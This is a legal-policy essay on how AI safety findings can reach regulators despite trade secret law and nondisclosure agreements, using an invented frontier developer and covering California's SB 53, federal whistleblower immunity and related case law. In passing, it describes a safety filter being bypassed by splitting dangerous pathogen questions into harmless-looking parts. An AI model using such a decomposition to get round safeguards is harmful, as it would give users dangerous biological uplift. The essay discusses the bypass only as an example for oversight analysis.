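# How AI safety information can lawfully reach regulators despite trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

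## Safety information, the legal barriers and the kinds of legal protection

Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold most of the known information about the dangers of their own models. They test the models before release and record their conclusions in internal reports and memos. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to oversee this work and need some of that information to do so. Two bodies of law can prevent them from getting it. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable secrets against disclosure, and contract law lets an employer bind its staff to silence. Over several decades, legislatures, agencies and courts have made exceptions to both. Many of these exceptions predate modern AI, and their coverage is uneven. A rule may protect a report to one agency but not the same report to another.

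### Three pieces of information

An invented company makes the problem concrete. Fernhill, of San Francisco, trains its models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which makes it a "frontier developer" under California law, and its revenue of more than $500 million a year makes it a large one. It has just finished a model that it has not released. Its servers hold, among much else:

- the weights of the unreleased model, which are the numbers learned in training that make the model work;
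- an evaluation result, the outcome of a test of what the model can do, which shows that the model exceeds the threshold Fernhill itself set for help with biological weapons;
- an internal memo in which two engineers conclude that a safeguard fails: a filter that should block questions about dangerous pathogens lets them through when the user splits them into harmless-looking parts.

A regulator with the weights could run the model on its own machines, repeat Fernhill's tests and try new ones. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Hattingh (2025) argues that a high-level description of a test sometimes cannot convey the risk, in which case outsiders may need "deep access" to databases or to the weights.

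The evaluation result would show the regulator only that the model exceeds Fernhill's own threshold for danger. That matters legally in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes such thresholds and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A regulator who knew the score could check whether Fernhill had taken the steps it promised for a model above the threshold. But the score is hard to interpret without the method behind it, and evaluation methods are still changing. NIST, the federal standards institute, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

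A regulator would learn from the memo about a particular defect and the date by which Fernhill's engineers knew of it. If the company later told the public that the filter works, the memo would be evidence that this was false.

The harm from a leak differs just as much. Whoever copies the weights can run the model at once, without paying to train it, and nobody can recall the copy. A thief can't run a score, but a rival would learn from it what is achievable, and a hostile government would learn which company's servers are worth attacking. The danger of the memo depends on its detail. Reporting that the filter misses some questions does little damage, but the exact sequence of questions would let anyone with access to the model get past the filter until Fernhill repairs it.

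These differences affect how broad a disclosure rule should be. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, warns in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring someone with access to them. If such a law protected disclosure to the public, it could also help foreign powers or criminals replicate dangerous capabilities.

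### The legal barriers

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information that meet those conditions. Courts apply this definition case by case. Fernhill's weights would almost certainly qualify. The memo might too, even though it records a failure, since Hattingh includes test procedures and knowledge of what does not work among the things an AI company can claim as trade secrets. The score is less certain because Fernhill would have to show that keeping it secret has competitive value, though Hattingh notes that merely having reached a capability can meet that test. Often nobody knows whether information qualifies until a court rules, so a company has good reason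 to treat doubtful cases as secrets until then.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person from sharing specified information. It can cover more than trade secret law does, because the parties may include information that has no commercial value. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can bind even a person who only repeats public facts. OpenAI presented departing employees with terms of this kind, which became public in 2024. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce such contracts against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that the contracts still deter people, because an employee cannot know beforehand how a court will decide.

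Suppose one of the memo's two authors emails it to a state official. Fernhill can sue her for misappropriation of a trade secret. The U.S. Code defines misappropriation to include disclosure without consent by someone who knew she had a duty to keep the secret, and the definition has no exception for good motives. Fernhill can also dismiss her and sue her for breaching her NDA.

An engineer who gives safety information to a regulator could in principle be prosecuted, but her conduct doesn't match the crime well. Under the criminal provisions that begin with the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that she intended or knew that the owner would suffer injury. An engineer who sends a memo to an official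 out of concern for public safety doesn't mean to give anyone that economic benefit. She would have that intent if she took the model's weights to a competitor, and the maximum sentence rises to fifteen years if she knows that a foreign government will benefit.

Each of these consequences has its own legal basis, so a defence against one may leave the others untouched.

### Four kinds of protection

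The phrase "whistleblower protection" can refer to any of four rules that do different work.

An **immunity** is a rule that a person cannot be liable for a given disclosure. The most important one for AI companies in the United States is a 2016 provision of the U.S. Code. It protects individuals from liability under any federal or state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". A separate part covers court documents filed under seal. The provision does not protect the person's job. It also leaves other unlawful acts punishable and gives unlawful access to material as an example, so an engineer who broke into a colleague's files to get the memo would still be liable for the break-in.

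**Anti-retaliation protection** forbids employers from punishing a person for certain disclosures. California's SB 53 added such a rule for AI companies as section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a dismissed employee who sues must show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She may ask the court for temporary relief during the case, but she has usually lost her job before she sues.

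An **anti-waiver clause** prevents a contract from taking away a statutory right. LawAI recommends the federal statute that protects people who report securities fraud as a model. The statute's protections "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". If an employer tries to enforce a conflicting term, the employee can answer that it has no effect. But it may still be legal for an employer to have employees sign such a term, and an employee who has never heard of the clause may assume the term is binding.

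An **anti-impeding rule** goes further and makes the obstruction itself unlawful. The standard example is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede" an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore act against a company over a restrictive contract even if no employee kept silent because of it. LawAI suggests that making such contracts unenforceable may be less controversial than prohibiting them. That is plausible, but with a prohibition nobody has to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a contract is enforceable.

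Statutes often combine these rules. For example, a single sentence in California's section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating for a protected disclosure and from making or enforcing a contract that prevents such a disclosure.

The memo can be used to test all four. Suppose Fernhill has publicly stated that its filter works, and a contractor it hired to attack the model's safeguards sends the memo in confidence to the California Attorney General. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the contractor suspects a violation of law. The federal immunity applies to any "individual" and fully protects her against a trade secret claim.

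She has little other legal protection. Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", which the act's text in AGORA defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A California Assembly analysis of the bill listed the removal of contractors from its whistleblower protections among the legislators' changes. Fernhill can therefore end her contract without violating that section, and the section's ban on silencing contracts does not cover her NDA. The securities anti-waiver clause preserves only the rights in its own statute, and the SEC's rule concerns communications with the SEC, while she wrote to the Attorney General. If Fernhill sued over the NDA, she would have to hope that a court refused to enforce it on public policy grounds.

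A salaried member of Fernhill's safety-testing team could be in the opposite position. Suppose that Fernhill has made no false statement and broken no other law, and that she is worried about the danger itself. LawAI describes a similar case, in which testers can coax a model, with a little effort, into giving very effective help with bioweapons, and notes that a company might deploy the model without violating any law. If the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the memo discloses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, section 1107.1 protects her job and bars Fernhill from enforcing an NDA to stop the report. The federal immunity does not apply, because she suspects no violation of law. Fernhill could still bring a trade secret claim. She could reply that the claim is itself retaliation, but the section's wording does not settle whether it is.

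### Three ways for information to travel

Both women are insiders who report on their own initiative. Information can also reach government when the company submits it or the state demands it, and the legal barriers affect each route differently.

Nondisclosure agreements, trade secret suits and dismissal are mainly risks for insiders. But an insider who takes those risks can give regulators information that the company would never volunteer.

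When the company submits information itself, it consents to the disclosure, so neither trade secret law nor the NDA prevents it. The company may still worry that the receiving office will pass the information on, which California partly addresses by exempting these reports from its public records law. The larger limitation is that a company sends only what the law requires or what it chooses to add. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If Fernhill's staff already use the new model, the bioweapons score might appear in such a summary. The memo probably would not reach the state this way, because the act's list of critical safety incidents does not include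 a filter failure that occurs in a test and causes no harm. The act does not require developers to hand over weights.

The European Union has the clearest power to demand safety information. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs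 pratiques de sécurité*).

An NDA between Fernhill and its engineers is little obstacle here, because the company itself has to answer. But officials who have never heard of the memo can only ask broadly for records of safeguard tests, and Fernhill's lawyers make the first decision about what the request covers. A tip from an insider could make the demand much more precise.

### The oversight bodies

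An oversight body is a government office that receives or demands safety information, whether or not it has power to act on it. These are the main ones:

- California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and their confidential summaries of risk from internal use.
- The California Attorney General receives reports from covered employees and is the only official who can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.
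- In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will make rules for frontier developers under the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- The SEC takes reports of possible securities violations, which can include misleading investors about safety.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
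- Britain's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, on roughly eight times the $10 million a year that CAISSI receives, by the count in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and runs a confidential channel for people who work with their providers, the Whistleblower Tool that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

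Classified information has its own rules, and immunity from trade secret claims does not give anyone permission to disclose it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order asks participating developers to give the government access to models above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

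## Trade secret law and government access to secrets, 1979 to 2026

Modern US trade secret law dates largely from 1979, when the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Every state except New York and North Carolina has since enacted a version of it. Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996 and gave their owners a federal right to sue in 2016. The law professor Villasenor (2025) set out this history for a House subcommittee in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* and noted that the state and federal definitions of a trade secret are worded almost identically.

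Almost everywhere, therefore, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. If one of Fernhill's three items fails any of these conditions, Fernhill has no trade secret claim over it and must rely on its NDAs.

### Secrecy and reasonable measures

All three items are secret today, but they would not all stay secret once Fernhill released the model. The law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, which include reverse engineering and independent discovery. The weights would stay secret longest, because customers see only the model's answers, and a rival who trains an imitation on those answers still doesn't have the weights. The memo's main finding would be much easier to discover, since any customer who thinks of splitting a question into harmless-looking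 parts can see that the filter lets it through. An outside laboratory could also run its own test of whether the model helps with biological weapons and publish a score close to Fernhill's.

In a lawsuit, Fernhill would have to prove that outsiders could not easily have found the information. The federal appeals court that covers California settled this in July 2026, when it threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power. The trial judge had put the burden on XP, telling jurors that it must show that outsiders could have worked out Comet's alleged secrets by lawful means, such as reverse engineering. The appeals court ruled that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

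The most detailed public account of how an AI developer guards its secrets is the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. It describes guards, cameras, badges that opened only certain floors, and logs of file transfers. One system raised an alert if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google limited access to the files at issue to staff whose jobs concerned them, and every employee signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence".

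These measures did not stop Ding from uploading more than 1,000 files over a year, but the law requires only reasonable measures, and a successful theft does not show that they were unreasonable. A claim fails when the owner took no measures. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed Rebecca Trinidad's claim that OpenAI had taken her "protocols and frameworks" for AI development. According to a case summary from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, she had developed them in conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and had not alleged any step to keep them secret.

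Fernhill probably keeps its weights behind its strictest controls, while the memo may sit in a shared folder that hundreds of people can open. That alone would not end the memo's trade secret protection, provided that everyone with access owes the company a duty of confidence. A company therefore has a reason to make everyone sign an NDA even if it has no wish to silence critics, because the signatures are evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The same NDA may later deter an engineer from calling a regulator.

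### Value from secrecy

The weights easily meet the last condition, because a rival who obtained them would save the whole cost of training. Nobody at Fernhill can explain what the billions of numbers mean, but Villasenor argues that a company can own a secret it does not understand, because the definition concerns what outsiders know and does not mention the owner's understanding. He adds that an owner who sues must describe the secret in enough detail for the court to identify it. That is hard for an algorithm that a system developed by itself, but Fernhill could point to the file that contains its weights.

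Test methods can have value for the same reason. Hattingh gives the example of a new and very efficient test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone, so the developer would have to keep the entire procedure secret. Villasenor includes knowledge gained in testing about how to improve a system. The memo contains some of this knowledge. A rival that read it would learn that one filter design does not work and could skip the weeks Fernhill spent finding that out.

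It is harder to say whether the bare conclusion that the filter fails has value of this kind or only embarrasses Fernhill. The company could argue that it has such value because the statute's definition covers all forms of technical information with "actual or potential" value, with no exception for unfavorable information. Since 2016, the definition has referred to value that another person could obtain from "the disclosure or use" of the information. A competitor could profit from disclosure alone by showing the memo to Fernhill's customers.

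However, the statute requires that the information's value come from being unknown to people who could profit from it. Fernhill's main loss would come from customers and officials reacting to the truth, even if no rival used the finding. The federal appeals court in Washington drew a similar line in 1983 in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, a dispute over the release of safety data about lenses implanted in the eye. It held that competitive harm means harm from competitors' use of the information, not from embarrassing publicity. The case concerned freedom of information law, so it offers an analogy but does not bind a court hearing a trade secret claim.

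A ruling on passwords by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia offers a second analogy. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, the court held that passwords lack independent economic value because they only unlock something valuable, and their owner can change them in seconds. The exact sequence of questions that defeats Fernhill's filter is similar, though repairing a filter takes longer than changing a password. The court left open the possibility that a password embodying a special method might qualify as a trade secret, and Fernhill could argue that its engineers' sequence embodies one.

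Trade secret law probably protects the memo's technical explanation but not the plain statement that the filter fails. If so, an engineer who told an official only "the filter misses questions that a user splits up" would disclose no trade secret, though she might still breach her NDA. Her report would also be less useful to the official, who could not check it without the details. She would also be relying on a prediction of how a court would rule.

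### How courts have treated AI companies' files

The Ding case shows how closely a court may examine a company's claim to trade secrets. Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train large AI models. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, and that prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so the case did not test whether model weights or safety findings qualify as trade secrets.

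Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that the prosecution was treating a company's rules for employees as criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. But it found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets, according to the defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026).

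On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

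The jury rejected most of the alleged secrets even though they came from one of the world's best-guarded companies, so a "confidential" stamp is weak evidence that a document contains a trade secret. The theft convictions also rested on evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming in China, and an engineer's safety report to a regulator is not evidence of such intent. Chhabria called the evidence of Ding's intent "overwhelming" in a June 2026 order, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

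In the main civil case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI over the departure of several employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and cited only eight former xAI employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

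xAI's second version focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file the claim again. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, she reasoned, and a contrary ruling could make employers liable whenever they did it. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI is suing Li separately and that he denies wrongdoing.

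Because Lin ended the case at the pleading stage, nobody had to prove that particular files were secrets. She also never reached the question of how a company could show that a rival's model contains a stolen technique. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this question to be among the hardest in the field. A developer that sues its own engineer for reporting to the government would not face it, because disclosure is misappropriation even if the recipient never uses the secret, and the email to the regulator would prove the disclosure.

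### Secrecy and the government's power to demand information

Even if all three items are trade secrets, secrecy alone does not entitle Fernhill to withhold them from a government body with legal power to demand them. The usual authority for this is *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision about the government's own secrets. A law student had asked for the Federal Reserve's instructions on monetary policy before their scheduled publication. In deciding whether the Federal Reserve could delay their release, the Court looked at how judges treat commercial secrets in ordinary lawsuits and observed that "there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets". In such lawsuits, judges weigh the owner's interest in secrecy against the other side's need for the information. They seldom forbid disclosure altogether and more often issue a protective order that limits who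 may see the material.

Those remarks concerned evidence in civil cases and were not the main holding, but the same approach governs agency demands. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Fernhill could dispute any of these points and could also ask for conditions, such as inspection of the weights on its own premises. Villasenor, who generally warns against compelled disclosure, accepts that AI companies should not use trade secrets to escape liability. He notes that protective orders let outside experts examine source code while it remains a trade secret.

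An agency can use this power only if the law grants it. The federal centre that tests models under voluntary agreements cannot rely on *Merrill* to obtain a model that Fernhill declines to provide. The SEC can subpoena the memo, but only in an investigation of possible securities violations.

### The common-law privilege to disclose

Before Congress passed any immunity for people who volunteer information without a subpoena, their main defence to a trade secret claim was a privilege in the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised this privilege in 1995 in its *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*. According to comment c to section 40, courts are likely to recognise a privilege to disclose another's trade secret when the information is relevant to public health or safety, to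 a crime or tort, or to another matter of substantial public concern. Whether the privilege applies depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person obtained the secret.

The memo fits this description well. It concerns public safety, its author came by it in her ordinary work, and she would be sending it to an official who deals with such risks. Sending a copy of the weights would be much harder to justify, since she could explain the danger without it.

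The privilege also extends to danger where nobody has broken the law, so it could matter to Fernhill's salaried safety tester, whom the federal immunity of 2016 does not cover. But a Restatement is only a summary of the law that courts may follow or ignore, and a judge would weigh the factors after the tester had made the disclosure. In a federal case, Fernhill could argue that Congress considered the subject in 2016 and chose to protect only reports of suspected violations. The tester could answer that Congress was adding a firm protection and did not show any intention to abolish an older, less certain one. The privilege would also be a defence only to the trade secret claim, not to a suit over an NDA.

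### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

When a statute requires the company itself to hand over secrets, the company may object under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied that rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data.

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress amended the law so that the EPA could use one company's data in considering a competitor's application, generally in return for payment by the competitor. The amendments also let the EPA disclose health, safety and environmental data to members of the public, but it could disclose manufacturing processes only if that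 was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on its studies, sued to stop the EPA from using its data for competitors' applications or disclosing it.

The Court first held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets, even though they are intangible, to the extent that state law treats them as property. The law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, did treat them as property, so Monsanto's data qualified. The Court then asked whether the government had interfered with a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning an expectation of secrecy that Monsanto could sensibly have relied on when it paid for the studies and submitted them. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

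| Date of submission | What pesticide law provided at the time | Would disclosure by the EPA be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

The Court's decision depended on the explicit promise. For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute against leaks by federal officials. The Court replied that the act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so it did not guarantee that Congress would never authorise any. Monsanto knew the terms when it chose to submit the latest data in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide. The Court held that such an exchange was not a taking as long as the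 conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

The Supreme Court left the law in force, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of it. The Court set aside the trial court's order forbidding the EPA to carry out the challenged provisions. It held that any taking would be for a public use and that Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards. A constitutional claim of this kind may therefore cost the government money without keeping the information from the public.

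Monsanto objected to competitors benefiting from its studies, not to EPA scientists reading them to judge Monsanto's own products. The Court explained that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that the owner loses the property once others have the information. When an official reads a document in confidence, competitors learn nothing from it. A statute that required Fernhill to give the memo and the score to a regulator, and required the regulator to keep them confidential, would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one that required Fernhill to publish them.

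A legislature that does want publication can also draw on the 1978 amendments, which separated findings about danger from the means of making the product. In Fernhill's case, the score and the memo's conclusion would count as findings about danger, and the weights as the means of making the product.

It is uncertain whether a legislature could make publication a condition of selling an AI model, as Congress did for pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special benefit that the government grants in exchange for property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A state that relied on *Monsanto* would have to persuade a court that a frontier model is closer to a hazardous product like a pesticide than to an ordinary one like raisins, and the bioweapons score would be strong evidence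 for that argument.

### Philip Morris v. Reilly and the challenge to California's data law

A company can have a protected expectation of secrecy even if no official promised it confidentiality. In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held the law unconstitutional. Hattingh explains that the companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed them to keep their ingredients secret.

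The judges who reached that result disagreed on some of the reasons, so the decision gives less guidance than its outcome suggests. It also went further than *Monsanto* by blocking the law instead of leaving the companies to seek payment. Still, the threat to their property came from publication, and a competing cigarette maker would have learned nothing from an ingredient list that stayed in the state health department's files.

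Hattingh sees the case as a warning for AI legislation. Expectations about AI are still forming, and if early statutes let developers redact every trade secret from their public safety documents, whatever the danger, companies may later argue that those statutes gave them a reasonable expectation of secrecy. He therefore wants legislatures to include an exception for safety-critical information in the first laws. The argument is persuasive for information that a state might later want to publish, but it matters less for confidential reports to a regulator, which leave the secret intact.

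Federal courts in California are now considering how these principles apply to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models, and LawAI notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, arguing among other things that the law takes its property without compensation.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI "not likely to succeed" on the takings claim as pleaded, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The complaint was too general and abstract. But Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure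 law* (2026), so a more specific complaint might do better. The appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Under the ruling, Fernhill probably could not defeat a disclosure law with a general statement that safety tests are proprietary. It would have to identify what in the score or the memo is secret and explain how publication would destroy the secret's value.

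### What binds officials afterwards

Once a federal agency has the information, two statutes largely determine whether the agency can disclose it. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is removal from the job and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under this section. But a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information, arguing that the release would violate the section.

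The section applies to federal officials, so it does not bind California's Attorney General or the staff of the state's Office of Emergency Services, who are subject to state law. It also doesn't generally cover outside contractors, so an agency that hired a private laboratory to test Fernhill's model would need to bind the laboratory by contract.

The other statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that it obtained from a person. For 45 years, most courts held that information a company was required to submit was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future.

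The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the federal food stamp programme, and the Court ruled that the department could withhold the figures. It held that information is confidential at least where it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy". The Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gives no assurance. Villasenor therefore recommends that the government give AI companies an express assurance whenever they must disclose trade secrets.

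This decision largely removes the problem of the damaging finding from freedom of information law, because Fernhill would not have to show that the memo has value to a rival. The memo would count as commercial information, since Fernhill has a commercial interest in its product's safety, and the company would need to show that it keeps such memos private. An assurance of privacy from the agency would strengthen its case. The decision helps confidential reporting by giving companies less reason to fear that a candid report will reach the newspapers. But the public may be unable to learn from the agency's files that a regulator knew of a failing safeguard and did nothing.

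Legal duties of confidence do not stop hackers. Villasenor points out that intruders have stolen government data on millions of people, and argues that a database of AI companies' secrets would be a prime target. He cites a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have required developers to report how they protect their model weights. A hacker with those reports would know which defences to defeat. The objection is strongest for such security details and for the weights themselves, which is a good reason for officials to examine the weights on the developer's machines and keep no copy. It is much weaker for the score or for a one-line statement that a filter fails.

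## Nuclear plants and federal contractors: bans on silencing agreements, 1990 to 2026

An employer can pay someone to keep quiet about information even when trade secret law does not protect it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, banned such agreements in 1990, after a worker at an unfinished plant in Texas settled a complaint on terms that kept him from testifying about the plant's safety.

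### The Comanche Peak settlement

Joseph Macktal was an electrician for Brown & Root, the company building the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Starting in late 1985, he visited the company's in-house safety programme six times to raise safety concerns. When Brown & Root gave him a report about his absences in January 1986, he replied that managers were harassing him for revealing safety problems and asked to be relieved of his duties until federal agencies resolved the matter. The company treated his letter as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

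Macktal complained to the Department of Labor under section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety issues. On the day set for the hearing, he and Brown & Root settled for $35,000, of which his lawyers took $20,000. According to *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (Wisdom, 1991), Macktal promised in paragraph 3 of the settlement not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the plant's safe operation and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness.

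The NRC at first accepted this, writing in December 1988 that it did "not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulations" (Peterson, 1989, *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment*). A Senate subcommittee then investigated and documented a $30,000 payment to an employee by Gibbs & Hill, another contractor at the plant. In April 1989 the NRC warned plant operators that such agreements were unacceptable and asked them to search their files. The NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989) records that the first replies identified more than a dozen other agreements with restrictive or questionable wording, some of them settlements of ordinary lawsuits.

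Macktal's case shows how little an employee gains from the general principle that courts will not enforce contracts that violate public policy. The Secretary of Labor struck out paragraph 3 of his settlement on that ground and approved the rest. In 1991 the appeals court ruled that she could only accept the settlement as written or reject it. The Department of Labor again held that the paragraph violated public policy in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). The department later dismissed his claim, and in 1999, thirteen years after he had left the plant, he was back before the appeals court.

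### What the nuclear rule forbids

The NRC's rule took effect on 20 April 1990, two decades before the SEC adopted its own anti-impeding rule. Of the 43 comments on the draft, 36 opposed it and none expressed satisfaction with it. The version for conventional reactor licences, section 50.7(f) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), bars any agreement affecting employment from containing a term that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from taking part in protected activity. The word "discourage" extends the ban to terms that allow workers to speak but penalise them for doing so.

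Workers are protected when they give the NRC information about potential violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". They can therefore report a hazard without alleging that anyone broke the law, whereas the federal trade secret immunity of 2016 would require such an allegation. *Employee protection*, a parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for newer types of licence, was in force in July 2026 and also bans terms that discourage reports to the employer.

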